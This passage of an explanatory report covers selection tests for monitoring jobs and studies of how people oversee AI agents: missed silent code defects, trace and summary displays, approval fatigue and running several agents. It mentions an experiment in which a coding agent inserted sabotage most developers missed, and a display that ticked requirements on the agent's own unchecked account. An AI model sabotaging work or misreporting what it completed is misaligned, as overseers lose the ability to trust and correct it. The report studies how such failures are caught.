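These correlations are modest, but Flanker Squared was consistent. Coyne and colleagues left out Simon Squared because it had failed to predict training results in the first study, yet it was the only one of the three tests that significantly predicted the sailors' analysis errors. The jobs are different, but these conflicting results are another reason to suspect that the sailors' result was partly luck.

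Both studies showed the Navy how the tests work when the scores have no consequences for the people taking them. About 6,000 people a year take the Navy's aviation selection battery, and about 1,100 pilots enter training. Applicants are keen to practise. When the Navy added a new map-reading test in 2023, an unofficial practice version was available within three weeks.

Coyne and colleagues could measure this effect on a test because the students retook one of the battery's spatial tests in the laboratory. Test-takers see an aircraft's heading and have to find, for example, the southern car park in its camera view. The laboratory scores correlated with training results at .18 to .26. The same students' official scores did not predict training results and correlated with the laboratory scores at only .03. Applicants can solve the items by subtracting one compass bearing from another or by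 turning a compass drawn on scrap paper, so the official test may no longer measure spatial ability.

Range restriction alone does not explain this. The official scores were bunched near the maximum and varied only half as much as the laboratory scores, but halving the spread would reduce a correlation of .50 to about .28, which is still far above .03.

The Squared tests may be at least as easy to practise for, so an employer who adopts them should repeat the validation every few years with real applicants' scores.

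### Tests built for monitoring

Another approach is to test monitoring itself. DLR's monitoring test, MonT, shows traffic flowing through a simulated network. In each five-minute scenario, the person first watches the automation control the traffic and tries to work out its rules, then takes over and controls the traffic by hand. While the person watches, an eye tracker records how much of the time they look at the parts of the display that matter at that moment.

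Bruder and colleagues gave the test to 90 applicants for jobs with DFS and the airline Lufthansa. Where people looked during the automated phase weakly predicted how well they controlled the traffic afterwards (r = −.214), explaining less than 5% of the variance. The correlation is negative presumably because a lower control score was better. In the two scenarios that were neither too easy nor too hard, DLR's tests of attention and concentration had correlations of .25 to .54 with where people looked. Their correlations with how well people controlled the traffic were neither large nor consistent.

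The attention tests predicted who would look in the right places, but looking there didn't ensure good control. The automation also never failed during the test, so nobody had a failure to catch. A later version could include planted failures. Grasshoff, Hasse and colleagues (2015), in *On the development of a monitoring test for selection of aviation operators*, describe the aim as finding people who detect errors in time and can take over. With enough planted failures, a monitoring test becomes a short sample of the job, and an employer needs fewer assumptions to connect the score with the work.

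DLR already uses job samples to select controllers. *Validating ATCO Selection and Training* (Seemüller, Hasse and colleagues, 2024) describes a process that begins with 11 cognitive tests, some of which cover sustained attention and vigilance. Applicants who pass then guide aircraft through a simulated airspace while solving problems they hear, and later stages include team exercises and an interview. The validation covers 603 trainees in initial training and 554 in on-the-job training, far more than the Navy studies. Its criteria are exam results and coaches' ratings on dimensions such as situational awareness and problem recognition. These are closer to monitoring than classroom grades are, but they are still judgments of trainees rather than counts of missed failures.

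### What a correlation is worth to an employer

Suppose that the correlation of .34 is correct, with the sign reversed so that high scorers do better, and that both scores are normally distributed. An employer who takes the top 30% of applicants by test score selects people who average 1.16 standard deviations above the mean on the test. Their expected performance is .34 × 1.16, or about 0.39, standard deviations above that of applicants chosen at random.

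The table repeats this calculation for both ends of the published interval and for other shares of applicants. The last column shows the percentage of people in the top half on the test who would also be in the top half on the job.

| Correlation | Gain from taking the top 10% | Top 30% | Top 70% | Upper half on both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| .09 | 0.16 | 0.10 | 0.04 | 53% |
| .34 | 0.60 | 0.39 | 0.17 | 61% |
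| .55 | 0.97 | 0.64 | 0.27 | 69% |

For an individual, 61% is not much better than chance. Even if the employer takes only the top 30%, about a third of the people chosen will perform below the applicants' average. A single score is therefore a poor reason to tell someone they are unsuited to the work.

The gain for a whole team can still matter. In the earlier example, operators caught 80% of failures on average, and their true hit rates had a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. A gain of 0.39 standard deviations raises the average to about 84%, so the team misses about 16 failures in every hundred instead of 20.

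An employer can get this gain only by rejecting most applicants. According to DFS's *40 years of success in selecting air traffic controllers* (2022), about 60,000 people have taken the German tests and just over 4,000, roughly 7%, have passed. If a single test with a correlation of .34 were used to select that 7%, the gain would be about 0.66 standard deviations. A firm that has to hire seven of every ten applicants would gain only 0.17 with the same test.

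### Selection, training, rotation or better displays

Selection also affects only new hires. If a tenth of the operators are replaced each year, the gain of four percentage points shrinks to less than half a point across all operators in the first year.

Rotating operators works immediately and for everyone. Mackworth's observers recovered completely after a half-hour break. If an operator's hit rate would otherwise fall from 85% to 75% over a two-hour watch, well-timed breaks could keep it up to ten points higher at the end. Rotation requires extra staff, who need time to catch up when they take over.

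A better display can help even more. Warnings based on where the operator was looking halved the rate of damage in the drone task, and people in the RoboLeader convoy found more targets when the software handled the spacing. The tasks differ too much to rank the methods precisely, but a modest gain from selection doesn't justify delaying fixes to a bad display.

Schrom and colleagues suggest that attention training might help robotics specialists. But a correlation between attention scores and errors can't show that raising the scores would reduce the errors, and the Navy applicants' experience suggests that practice can raise a score without improving the underlying ability. It makes more sense to train people on the displays they will use in the job, with planted failures and feedback on the ones they missed.

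Selection is most attractive when training is long and expensive and many people fail it. Of 3,447 Navy air traffic control students between 2014 and 2022, only 41% passed without an academic setback. Burgoyne and colleagues cite an estimate that raising a selection test's validity by .02 would prevent 15 failures in every 1,000 students, saving $1.5 million at $100,000 per failure. The tests that prompted this estimate measured clerical speed and the ability to assemble shapes, so an attention test would have to compete with them. The saving comes from fewer people failing the course, and the estimate doesn't measure how many aircraft conflicts the graduates will miss.

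### Unequal pass rates

A test that predicts performance can still exclude a larger share of one group than of another. In the United States, a common warning sign is one group's pass rate falling below four fifths of another's. The employer must then show that the test is valid and relevant to the job, and that the employer has looked for alternatives. The military has more leeway, but its tests raise the same problem. Among sailors already in the Navy, 58% of White sailors score high enough to qualify as air traffic controllers, compared with 25% of African American sailors. The figures are 52% for men and 31% for women.

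Attention tests rely less on schooling, so they might reduce these gaps. Burgoyne and colleagues compared White trainees with a combined group of Black, Hawaiian and American Indian trainees. The gap column gives the difference, in standard deviations, between the two groups' average scores. The pass rates are calculated from this gap, using a pass mark that 30% of the White trainees would reach.

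| Test | Gap | Pass rate in the other group | Ratio of pass rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selective visual arrays | 0.15 | 25% | .83 |
| Antisaccade | 0.19 | 24% | .79 |
| AFQT | 0.48 | 16% | .53 |
| Sustained attention to cue | 0.75 | 10% | .34 |

The choice of attention test matters, since one of them had a larger gap than the AFQT. The researchers describe the gaps on the first two as close to zero, but at this pass mark the antisaccade test would fall just below the four-fifths threshold. Only 44 people in the second group took that test, so the true gap could be from about −0.1 to 0.5. The antisaccade test also had a gap of 0.42 between men and women, so if 30% of men passed, about 17% of women would. All these people had already passed the Navy's tests, so the gaps among applicants may be larger.

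Adding a test with a small gap to one with a large gap narrows the difference in pass rates less than an employer might hope. If the Navy gave equal weight to the AFQT and selective visual arrays, which correlate at .24, the combined gap would be about 0.40, and the ratio of pass rates would rise only from .53 to .59. A lower pass mark would raise the ratio more, but it would also reduce the gain from selection. If 70% of White trainees passed the AFQT, about 52% of the other group would pass, a ratio of .74.

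Unequal pass rates don't by themselves show that a test underestimates one group. Researchers have to check whether people with the same score do equally well on the job, regardless of group. That requires a good measure of job performance and many people in each group, and the naval studies had too few people for a reliable answer. Until an employer has that evidence, considering an attention score alongside a sample of the work itself is safer than requiring every applicant to reach a pass mark.

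## What people miss when they oversee AI agents

A person who gives work to an AI agent usually has a different job from someone who watches a robot's camera. The agent, a program built on a language model, plans its own steps, runs commands, edits files or uses websites, and returns a finished piece of work, such as a new function in a program or a comparison of ticket prices. It may ask permission before a risky step. It also leaves a trace, a record of its actions and stated reasons, sometimes with screenshots. The person approves or refuses the requests, reads as much of the trace as they have time for, and checks the result. A wrong result can be harder to notice than a stuck robot because it can look just like a correct one.

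The number of agents can also be much larger. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reported in September 2026 that about 30,000 agents were running at once on its most used internal research platform, too many for anyone to follow one by one. The experiments on what people miss are much smaller, and in the two most informative ones each person checked one piece of work at a time.

### Four forms of oversight

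In July and August 2025, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu interviewed 17 developers who used coding agents at work (*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, 2026). Twelve of the developers worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers. The developers described four forms of oversight, and the last column of the table compares each with supervising robots.

| Form of oversight | What developers did | Closest equivalent with robots |
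|---|---|---|
| Control in advance | Wrote standing instructions and listed things the agent must never delete | Setting limits before a mission |
| Joint planning | Drafted a plan with the agent and split the work into small pieces | Choosing routes |
| Watching live | Glanced at the agent's log and stopped it if it went wrong | Watching the video and stepping in |
| Review afterwards | Read the changed code and ran tests | Analysing data that the vehicles bring back |

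Of the ways these developers oversaw agents, only live watching closely resembles the monitoring in most robot experiments, and they rarely did it. Most never made a point of reading the agent's reasoning while it worked. They noticed trouble from indirect signs, such as a run taking unusually long. Stepping in was also less effective than steering a robot back to its route. One developer found that redirecting an agent didn't get it back on track, so they had to stop it, rewrite the instructions and start again.

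Dhanorkar and colleagues suspect that the developers didn't watch because they gave the agents small, quick tasks. Tasks may already be getting larger. In *The Shift to Agentic AI*, Johnston, Holtz and colleagues (2026) analysed the use of Codex, OpenAI's agent for coding and other work. The share of individual users who gave it at least one task that would take an experienced person more than eight hours grew nearly tenfold in the first half of 2026. A long task gives an agent more time to go wrong and makes it less likely that anybody will watch.

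The developers talked most about reviewing the agent's work afterwards. Some were strict, and one read and approved every line of code that would become part of a larger system. Another let the agent do as it liked on a prototype. Many took shortcuts by judging the agent's plan instead of its code, taking passing tests as proof that the code was correct, or skimming the output for anything odd. The developers also tended to trust the agent on subjects they didn't know. One had released a feature in a programming language they hadn't known a month earlier, after reviewing every line and finding that the code "looked legit".

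Such shortcuts may save a lot of time while letting few mistakes through, if agents usually follow their plans and the tests are good. Interviews can't show how often the shortcuts let a mistake through, because the developers could only describe the mistakes they had found.

### Defects that pass the tests

Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, planted mistakes to measure what people miss when they oversee an AI agent. Thirty-six people who could program in Python each completed six tasks, in which they asked a coding agent to write a function for software that managed classes and members. They could read and edit the code, try it on their own examples and question the agent. Before handing the work over, they had to run a set of automatic checks, which the researchers had told them covered only basic functionality.

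The agent's first attempt was correct in two of the six tasks. In another two, it contained a blatant defect that made the checks fail, and a comment explained the problem. In the remaining two, it contained a silent defect, which broke one of the requirements but still passed the checks. Everyone did one task of each kind, saw how their solutions had turned out, and then did three more.

People found and fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects for which the researchers had a result, or 39%.

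| Task | Silent defect | Caught | Average confidence, 1 to 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conflicts | Merged two classes if one began just as the other ended | 1 of 12 (8%) | 4.08 |
| Attendance | Left members off the list for any class after their first | 3 of 12 (25%) | 4.08 |
| Equipment | Kept a machine's first status report instead of its latest | 4 of 12 (33%) | 4.00 |
| Waitlist | Kept a member's first listed request instead of the earliest | 5 of 11 (45%) | 4.27 |
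| Tags | Treated "HIIT" and "hiit" as different tags | 6 of 12 (50%) | 3.83 |
| Billing | Ignored refunds instead of subtracting them | 9 of 12 (75%) | 4.50 |

People rated how confident they were that their final solution met all the requirements. Their confidence was highest for Billing, where they did best, but only 0.42 points lower for Conflicts, where 11 of 12 people handed over faulty code. People rated their confidence at 4 or 5 in 34 of the 43 cases where they missed a silent defect.

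Detection varied so much between tasks that chance is an unlikely explanation, even with 12 people per task. The 95% intervals are about 0% to 38% for Conflicts and 43% to 95% for Billing. This variation makes it a problem to rank people using such tasks. At each task's average detection rate, someone with silent defects in Conflicts and Attendance would catch 0.33 of the two on average, while someone with them in Billing and Tags would catch 1.25. Because each person has only two silent defects, the second could easily score higher without being any better at the work.

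### Feeling careful and finding the defect

Dissanayake and colleagues distinguish three kinds of oversight. Perceived oversight is how carefully and successfully people think they evaluated the agent's work. Behavioural oversight is what they observably do, such as reading the code, running tests or asking the agent questions. Effective oversight is whether they found the defect and fixed it. A person could score well on the first two and still hand over faulty code.

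People's ratings of how thoroughly they had checked the agent's suggestions were more informative than their confidence. The ratings averaged 4.14 when people caught a silent defect and 3.49 when they missed it. But they were useful only for comparing a person with themselves. Someone who felt more thorough than usual had generally spent more time and run more tests. People who gave themselves higher ratings overall did not check significantly more than others, so an employer couldn't use the ratings to find the careful ones.

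Almost everyone did something beyond the required checks. The table tracks the 71 silent defects through the stages of being found and fixed.

| Stage | Cases |
|---|---|
| Did at least one extra check | 65 |
| Checked something relevant to the requirements | 40 |
| Produced evidence that exposed the defect | 35 |
| Understood the evidence | 30 |
| Fixed the defect | 26, plus 2 by other routes |

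The biggest drop is between the first two rows. Many people only reran the supplied example or asked the agent to "check" its code without saying what to look for. Neither would necessarily expose the defect in Billing. A person had to think of refunds, enter a charge with an equal refund, and see that the balance wasn't zero.

In 34 of the 43 misses, the person never produced evidence that would have exposed the defect. In five they produced it but didn't understand it, and in four they recognised the defect but failed to fix it. Missing a gauge that has drifted out of range is a different kind of failure, because anyone who looks at the gauge can see the fault. The faulty code was on the screen too, but people had to know what it should have done to see what was wrong with it. People who rated their Python skills higher tended to catch more of the silent defects.

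People spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught a defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they didn't. The difference exaggerates the value of slow checking, because anyone who found a defect also had to repair it. Gaze and heart rate did not reliably distinguish people who caught a defect from those who missed it, although eye tracking had helped predict when drone operators would fail.

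People caught 28% of silent defects in the first three tasks and 51% in the last three. Their checks more often exposed the defect and they understood the results better, though they were no more likely to do extra checks. Practice could explain some of this improvement. So could seeing their results on earlier tasks, since a person who had just learned that a confident answer was wrong had reason to suspect a trap.

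A visible failure may also make people more careful, but perhaps not for long. People caught 12 of 24 silent defects that came right after a blatant one, but only 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. This would fit the older findings on complacency, but only six people did the tasks in the second order, so the drop needs replication.

Two features of the experiment limit how far its results apply to daily work. Two thirds of the agent's first attempts were faulty, a high rate for a tool that people choose to use. The paper also doesn't report how often people changed code that was already right. Without that rate, nobody can calculate d′ or tell whether the people who caught more defects were better at recognising them or just more suspicious.

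### A display that made people surer

If people don't look in the right place, a better display might direct them there. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of this idea, each with 12 employees of a large technology firm. The agent was Magentic-UI, which carries out tasks in a web browser and records each step in a trace.

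In the first study, people ran three tasks at once with the standard trace. One task was to work out what a family would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts were wrong. In six of them, the agent couldn't find the price for a child and used an estimate. Three people noticed, but none of them reached the right answer. Many complained that the trace was long and repetitive.

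For the second study, the researchers designed three shorter summaries: a flowchart of the agent's steps, a paragraph with links to the evidence, and a specification. The specification listed the task's requirements, ticked off those the agent had met, and stated any assumptions it had made. When the agent's answer was wrong, people judged it correctly 39% of the time with the flowchart, 52% with the linked paragraph and 65% with the specification. The summaries were used with different tasks, which may explain some of the difference. When people accepted a wrong answer, they often explained that the agent's process had seemed reasonable. The developers who judged an agent by its plan reasoned in much the same way.

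The third study combined the specification with the full trace, so clicking a requirement showed the evidence for it. Twelve new people each judged eight finished answers, four with the standard trace and four with the new display. Half of the answers were wrong. The counts in the first two rows are derived from the published percentages and averages.

| | Standard trace | New display |
|---|---|---|
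| Wrong answers recognised | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
| Correct answers accepted | 22 of 24 | 24 of 24 |
| Average time when recognising a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Average confidence when accepting a correct answer, 1 to 7 | 5.05 | 4.71 |
| Average confidence when accepting a wrong answer, 1 to 7 | 3.64 | 4.82 |

Overall accuracy rose from 73% to 77%, but only because people rejected fewer correct answers; they didn't recognise any more wrong ones. They recognised wrong answers faster, although the study was too small to be sure of this (the 95% interval runs from 1.54 standard deviations faster to 0.12 slower).

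The change in confidence is more worrying. With the standard trace, people were clearly less sure when they accepted a wrong answer than when they accepted a correct one. With the new display, they were about equally sure of both, so someone who double-checks only the answers they feel unsure about would catch fewer mistakes. This result also comes from few judgments, and the interval for the increase in confidence about wrong answers (0.01 to 1.88 standard deviations) barely excludes zero.

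Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suggest that the green ticks may be to blame. The researchers had prepared the display by hand from the agent's own account of its work, so a requirement got a tick if the agent reported meeting it, whether or not it had. A display that ticked only requirements confirmed by an independent check might do better. Participants could also search the web themselves and had about five minutes for each answer. Several said they wouldn't take that much trouble in everyday use.

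### Approval fatigue

Requests for permission are supposed to let users stop a dangerous step before the agent takes it. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that it is hard for users to pursue their own goals while also approving actions, checking their accuracy and foreseeing their consequences. It also describes approval fatigue, in which people who must approve many requests in a row stop paying attention to what they are approving. It is a position paper that cites other people's accounts of this fatigue and contains no new measurements.

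Research on vigilance makes approval fatigue plausible, but approving requests quickly isn't always a mistake. If one request in 200 is harmful and reading each one properly takes 20 seconds, a person who approves everything unread is right 99.5% of the time, while a careful reader spends over an hour to catch one harmful request. That hour is probably wasted if the request would put a file in the wrong folder, but not if it would delete a customer database. To show that people approve requests too carelessly, a researcher has to know how often the requests are harmful and how much harm they would do, as well as how fast people approve them.

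Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, models what fatigue could do. The model uses 125 possible actions by a coding agent, such as installing a package or deleting files. A program scores the risk of each action and sends the riskier ones to a simulated reviewer. This reviewer catches every dangerous action until the number of reviews, ℓ, reaches a capacity, C. After that, the chance of catching one falls by two percentage points with each further review until it reaches 20%:

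chance of catching a dangerous action = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × (ℓ − C)), when ℓ is greater than C

A reviewer with a capacity of 25 catches only half of the dangerous actions by the 50th review and a fifth from the 65th onwards. When this reviewer saw every action, 57% of the dangerous ones got through. When the reviewer saw 64% of the actions, 42% of the dangerous ones got through, because the reviewer was less tired when they arrived. For a reviewer with a capacity of 50, sending 72% of the actions worked best and let 22% of the dangerous ones through, compared with 39% when the reviewer saw everything.

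This simulation had no human participants, and Turan says the result follows from the assumed fatigue. It may underestimate real reviewers because the simulated reviewer never gets a break, and breaks helped Mackworth's observers. It may also overestimate them because the simulated reviewer is perfect when fresh, whereas participants in the coding experiment missed most of the silent defects in their first three tasks. The model is a good reason to measure how real reviewers do on their 10th, 50th and 200th request, but not to set a limit of 25.

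The two experiments on checking finished work don't test approval fatigue, because neither asked people to approve a long series of actions. An experiment that did would need to hide harmful requests among harmless ones, then count how many harmful requests people approved and how many harmless ones they refused.

### Several AI agents at once

According to Johnston and colleagues, more than 10% of Codex users have three or more agents working at once at some point each week. This figure doesn't show whether those people could keep track of what the agents did.

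Evidence on how people cope with running several agents comes mainly from developers' own accounts. For *ParallelPilot*, Long, Shi and colleagues (2026) interviewed 14 people at their own research organisation, part of Microsoft, who regularly ran several coding sessions at once. Eight typically ran three. The most each person had run at once ranged from three to eight, except for one who described giving small, separate jobs to 20 sessions in the cloud. One said that with several features in progress your brain would be "fried quickly". Another couldn't remember what they had told the agent in the first window by the time they got back to it, and a third used only one screen to keep track.

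These are the developers' own impressions of their limits, and nobody tested whether they were right. They should be treated with caution, because people in the coding experiment often gave high confidence ratings to work that was wrong. The developers mostly noticed lost time. They often found that an agent had stopped at an error or a question while they were busy with another one. Developers see such a delay when they return to that agent's window, but they may not notice that a result they accepted was wrong, so wrong results are less likely to come up in an interview.

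A person can't read everything that even one agent writes. Long and colleagues cite measurements of coding agents that produced about 34 to 47 tokens (words or parts of words) per second, while an average adult reads about five. A person who read without stopping would get through 11% to 16% of one agent's output. With three agents writing at the same speed, the share would be about 4% to 5%. The developers therefore relied on summaries, notes and signs that an agent had stopped.

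The same researchers built a tool, also called ParallelPilot, that plans which tasks can run together, logs each session and flags agents that need attention. Sixteen developers did short coding tasks with and without it. With the tool, they completed tickets (small programming jobs) at a 63% higher rate and ran an average of one more agent at their busiest moment. They also reported that keeping track took less effort, and 14 of the 16 preferred the tool to their usual setup. But they did not feel significantly more in control or significantly more successful at redirecting agents.

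The participants chose how many agents to run, and having the tool led them to run an extra one. The experiment therefore can't show whether adding a fourth agent makes people miss more mistakes in the work of the other three. The aquarium study can't show this either, because everyone in it ran three tasks at once, with no comparison to doing the same tasks one at a time.

Researchers don't yet seem to have published a controlled study that assigns people different numbers of AI agents and counts the mistakes they catch, though one may exist in such a fast-moving field. Comparing developers who choose to run six agents with those who choose two would be a poor substitute, because those running six may be more skilled or have easier work. A better experiment would give the same people one, three and six agents in varying order, with the same number of silent defects planted each time, and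 separately measure how long stalled agents waited and how many defects people missed.

Researchers have done something similar with robots, and in one experiment people were less aware of the situation with eight robots than with four. We have no good reason to expect a drop of the same size with coding agents, whose overseers mostly judge finished work. Making agents more autonomous may not let a person oversee more of them, because an agent that works alone for longer usually returns more to review. By the fan-out formula, a person can oversee four agents if each works alone for two hours and its results take 40 minutes to check. The number is the same if each works for half an hour and its results take ten minutes to check.

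## Whether the test results carry over to AI oversight

Whether attention tests can help choose people to oversee AI agents depends on what makes failures hard to catch. Suppose that to catch a failure, a person must examine the right piece of work and then recognise that it is wrong, and that good attention control raises the chance of the first step from 70% to 90% but doesn't affect the second. Anyone who looks at a gauge can see that it is out of range, so people with good attention control catch 90% of gauge failures and the others catch 70%. If people recognise faulty code only 40% of the time when they examine it, those with good attention control catch 36% of code failures and the others catch 28%, so the gap shrinks from 20 percentage points to 8.

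With two groups of equal size, the correlation between attention control and catching a single failure falls from .25 to about .09. If everyone examined 80% of the code, a test that separated people who recognise faulty code 60% of the time from those who recognise it 30% of the time would have a correlation of .25 with catching the failure. These numbers are invented, but they show how attention control could matter just as much for looking in the right place and still predict much less well who catches the failure.

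### Where attention control should still count

The best argument that the test results carry over is that people overseeing AI agents also have to switch between them. *Too Long to Watch, Too Short to Leave* (2026), a study of people waiting for an agent to finish, found that those who turned to something else still had to monitor the agent at the same time, because it might finish, stall or ask a question at any moment. Attention control should predict how soon people notice a stalled AI agent about as well as it predicts how soon they notice a stuck robot, unless software alerts them to the stall. But they then have to remember what they asked the agent to do and work out what it has done, which probably depends more on memory and knowledge of the project than on attention control.

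Long watches are less common in AI work, so attention control should predict performance less well there. One developer told Long and colleagues that with five or six agents running, they were "pretty much always answering questions from the machine", which is very different from watching Mackworth's clock. Someone who reviews finished work can usually choose when to take a break. But for a person who approves agents' requests for a whole shift, attention control should predict performance at least as well as it does with robots, because attention tests have predicted how much accuracy declines when people have to sustain attention.

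Rare failures affect how well a study can measure the relevant abilities more than they affect which abilities matter. Long and colleagues cite an experiment with more than 100 developers in which 94% failed to detect sabotage inserted by a coding agent. When only 6% of people succeed, even a test that ranked everybody perfectly would correlate at about .50 with success. The observed correlation should therefore be lower than it would be if failures were more frequent or easier to detect. When failures are rare, people also expect fewer of them, and attention control may not predict who stays suspicious.

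### Where knowledge should count more

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for human oversight, distinguishes whether signs of a problem are accessible to the overseer from whether the overseer can detect them. A robot that stops moving gives a visible sign, but a fault in code may give none until somebody runs the right test. Most of the people who missed silent defects in the coding experiment never ran one. Attention control should predict monitoring performance less well when faults are hidden like this.

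Distractibility could still have some effect. Dissanayake and colleagues found that when people fixed a silent defect in a task, they spent 62% of their time not typing, compared with 43% when they didn't. They were probably reading and thinking during those pauses, and someone who is easily distracted may find that hard to keep up.

Attention control should also predict monitoring performance less well when nobody has defined what normal output looks like. A gauge has set limits, but a contract summary can be wrong in ways that nobody listed beforehand, so the overseer has to work out what a good summary would contain. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) describes workshops in which domain experts oversaw an AI system that graded students' tests. Most began by grading the tests themselves and comparing their grades with the AI's. This gave them a standard to judge by,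 but it meant doing the work that the AI was supposed to save them.

Some groups in the workshops later suggested checking only the tests where the AI was most likely to be wrong, such as those that received no points or full points, or that contained unusual answers. Choosing these cases takes reasoning and some knowledge of the AI's weaknesses. By Oberauer's definition, attention control only helps a person stick to such a plan once they have made it.

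The last difference is how much domain knowledge a judgement needs. People can see that a robot has stopped without knowing any engineering, but programming skill seemed to matter in the coding experiment. Beginners fixed 17% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57% (ρ = .34, p = .041). The trend is plausible, but the percentages are rough because participants rated their own Python skill and only six were beginners and seven advanced.

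Attention control could be a more useful predictor among people with similar knowledge. Suppose domain skill correlates at .50 with catching errors, attention control correlates at .30, and the two are unrelated. If an employer hires only qualified programmers and this halves the spread of domain skill, domain skill's correlation drops to about .28 and attention control's rises to about .33. Attention control would then be the better predictor, even though domain skill matters more for the work.

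### Judging one AI's advice

No published study appears to have given people cognitive tests and then scored how well they monitored several AI agents. The closest studies asked people to judge one AI recommendation at a time. Participants didn't have to switch between agents or watch them work, so these studies can show who evaluates AI output well, but not who keeps track of several agents well.

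In the largest study, *Cognitive Performance Under AI Advice* (Mizrak, Karakaya and Vatansever Durmaz, 2026), 780 employees in Türkiye worked through 24 workplace problems, such as choosing a supplier or planning stock. For each problem, they read the evidence, made a decision, and then saw an AI recommendation, which was wrong half the time. They could then keep or change their decision. Their final decisions were correct 47.5% of the time.

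| Measure | Correlation with correct decisions |
|---|---|
| Reasoning | .46 |
| Attention control | .44 |
| Working memory | .34 |
| Processing speed | .26 |
| AI literacy (rating) | .25 |
| Frequency of AI use (rating) | .06 |
| Trust in AI (rating) | −.01 |

The attention test was less reliable than the reasoning test (.72 against .81). Each test's correlation with correct decisions is about .55 after correction for measurement error. Each also predicted accuracy with the other measures held constant. The published odds ratios imply that someone with a 47.5% chance of deciding correctly would have about a 55% chance if they were one standard deviation higher in reasoning, 56% if they were one higher in attention control, and 50% if they were one higher in working memory.

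This is the best evidence so far that attention control helps people evaluate AI output, but it has weaknesses. The study measured attention control with eight right-or-wrong items of its own instead of an established test such as the antisaccade. People also took the cognitive tests after the scenarios, so anyone who was tired or had stopped trying could have done badly on both. That would raise all the correlations, but it wouldn't explain why attention control predicted accuracy with reasoning held constant.

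The score also measures how well people make decisions in general, not just how well they catch errors. People's final decisions were correct 53% of the time when the AI's recommendation was right, 45% when it was wrong and the AI sounded unsure, and 40% when it was wrong and the AI sounded confident. Mizrak and colleagues expected high scorers to be better at resisting confident wrong advice, but the results did not support this.

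### Thinking style and experience with AI

Need for cognition, or how much a person enjoys effortful thinking, might predict who bothers to check an AI's work, but results so far conflict. *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (2025) cites studies that found differences between people with high and low need for cognition, and another that found none, possibly because that study's task was too hard for everybody.

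In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), participants judged whether AI output contained errors. People with a high need for cognition had slightly higher odds of judging correctly (odds ratio 1.21, 95% interval .98 to 1.48). People who scored high on actively open-minded thinking, the willingness to consider evidence against one's own view, had lower odds (.72, interval .60 to .86).

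The second result would be surprising, and it may be reversed. The paper contradicts itself about the effect of one of its prompts, describing it both as fewer accurate responses and as fewer incorrect ones. If the analysis predicted mistakes, open-minded people did better and people with a high need for cognition did slightly worse. Until someone clears this up, employers shouldn't use either questionnaire to choose overseers.

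Experience with AI has more consistently been a poor predictor. In that paper, familiarity with and use of generative AI did not predict accuracy in any of the analyses. Among the Turkish employees, frequency of use was almost unrelated to correct decisions. In the coding experiment, people with more experience of AI agents were no better at fixing silent defects. These results suggest that using AI every day does little to help people catch its mistakes, so it may be a weak reason for an employer to prefer an applicant. The AI literacy rating was a somewhat better predictor, perhaps because it covers knowledge of AI as well as exposure to it.

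### Faces and texts

The best predictor may also depend on what the AI produces. *Domain-general object recognition predicts human ability to tell real from AI-generated faces* (Chow, McGugin and Gauthier, 2026) tested two groups of 250 people. On each trial, people saw a real face and an AI-generated one side by side for a second and a half, then clicked on the side where the real one had been. The second group was right about 65% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Some people were consistently better than others. When 100 people from the first group repeated the test a week later, their scores on the two tests correlated at .70.

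The researchers measured object recognition with invented shapes, so nobody could benefit from experience. In one test, people studied six shapes and later picked them out from similar ones. In the other, they saw a shape for a second or less and then chose the match from three options. In the second group, object recognition correlated with picking the real face at .20 (95% interval .08 to .32). Intelligence, measured with tests of vocabulary, grammatical reasoning and paper folding, correlated at only .08 (−.05 to .20). After correcting for measurement error, object recognition accounted for 18.5% of the variance and intelligence did not contribute significantly.

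An employer could predict much less than 18.5% of the variance, because the uncorrected correlation of .20 explains only 4%. The advantage over intelligence, which correlates at .08, is also uncertain. A rough test of the difference, allowing for the overlap between the two abilities, gives p = .07.

The evidence that object recognition predicts success better than face recognition does is weaker still. In the first group, the two correlated with success almost equally, at .22 for object recognition and .20 for face recognition, although Vanderbilt University's *New study examines why some people can more easily detect AI imagery* says that face recognition skill did not predict success. Object recognition was the better predictor only in analyses that included both, and those results were fragile. According to the study's supplement, replacing 32 attentive people with 32 who had failed attention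 checks reduced the standardised effect of object recognition from .49 to .17.

Other researchers found that face recognition ability did matter. In *Too good to be true*, 36 people who were exceptional at recognizing faces outperformed a typical group by 15% and a group of motivated volunteers by 7% at telling AI faces from real ones.

Results with text were different. Chein, Martinez and Barone (2024), in *Can human intelligence safeguard against artificial intelligence?*, asked 187 people to judge whether short texts came from a person or an AI. People who did better on a reasoning test with visual patterns were also better at telling the texts apart. The published figures imply a correlation of about .30. The usual flanker difference score predicted nothing, but it is too unreliable for this to be strong evidence that attention control doesn't matter. Accuracy on the flanker task did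 predict who could pick the human-written one from a pair of social media comments.

Reasoning therefore predicted success with text but apparently not with faces, even though both tasks asked people to tell AI output from the real thing. Skill at detecting AI faces may not carry over to voices either. In the preprint *Human detection of AI-generated faces and voices is not domain-general*, Ivory, McGettigan and colleagues (2026) found no sign of a general ability to detect both. However, average accuracy for voices was only 54%, so close to guessing that chance might have hidden a modest link between the two skills.

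These studies are only indirect evidence about oversight, because they tested whether people could spot AI-generated faces, whereas an overseer already knows that an AI did the work and has to find its mistakes. Chow and colleagues also used faces from an early image generator, because faces from newer ones would fool almost everybody. *Hyperrealism in AI face detection is context-dependent* (Gauthier, 2026) extends the work to faces made by ChatGPT-4o and also reports that object recognition predicts accuracy. But the results are a reason not to assume that one test will suit every kind of AI work. A test that predicts who notices a fault in a generated floor plan might not predict who notices one in a contract.

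### A study that could settle the question

A study could compare attention control and domain skill fairly if it measured both equally well. Software would suit such a study because researchers can establish whether code is correct. Three hundred programmers would take the tests a week before they oversaw any agents.

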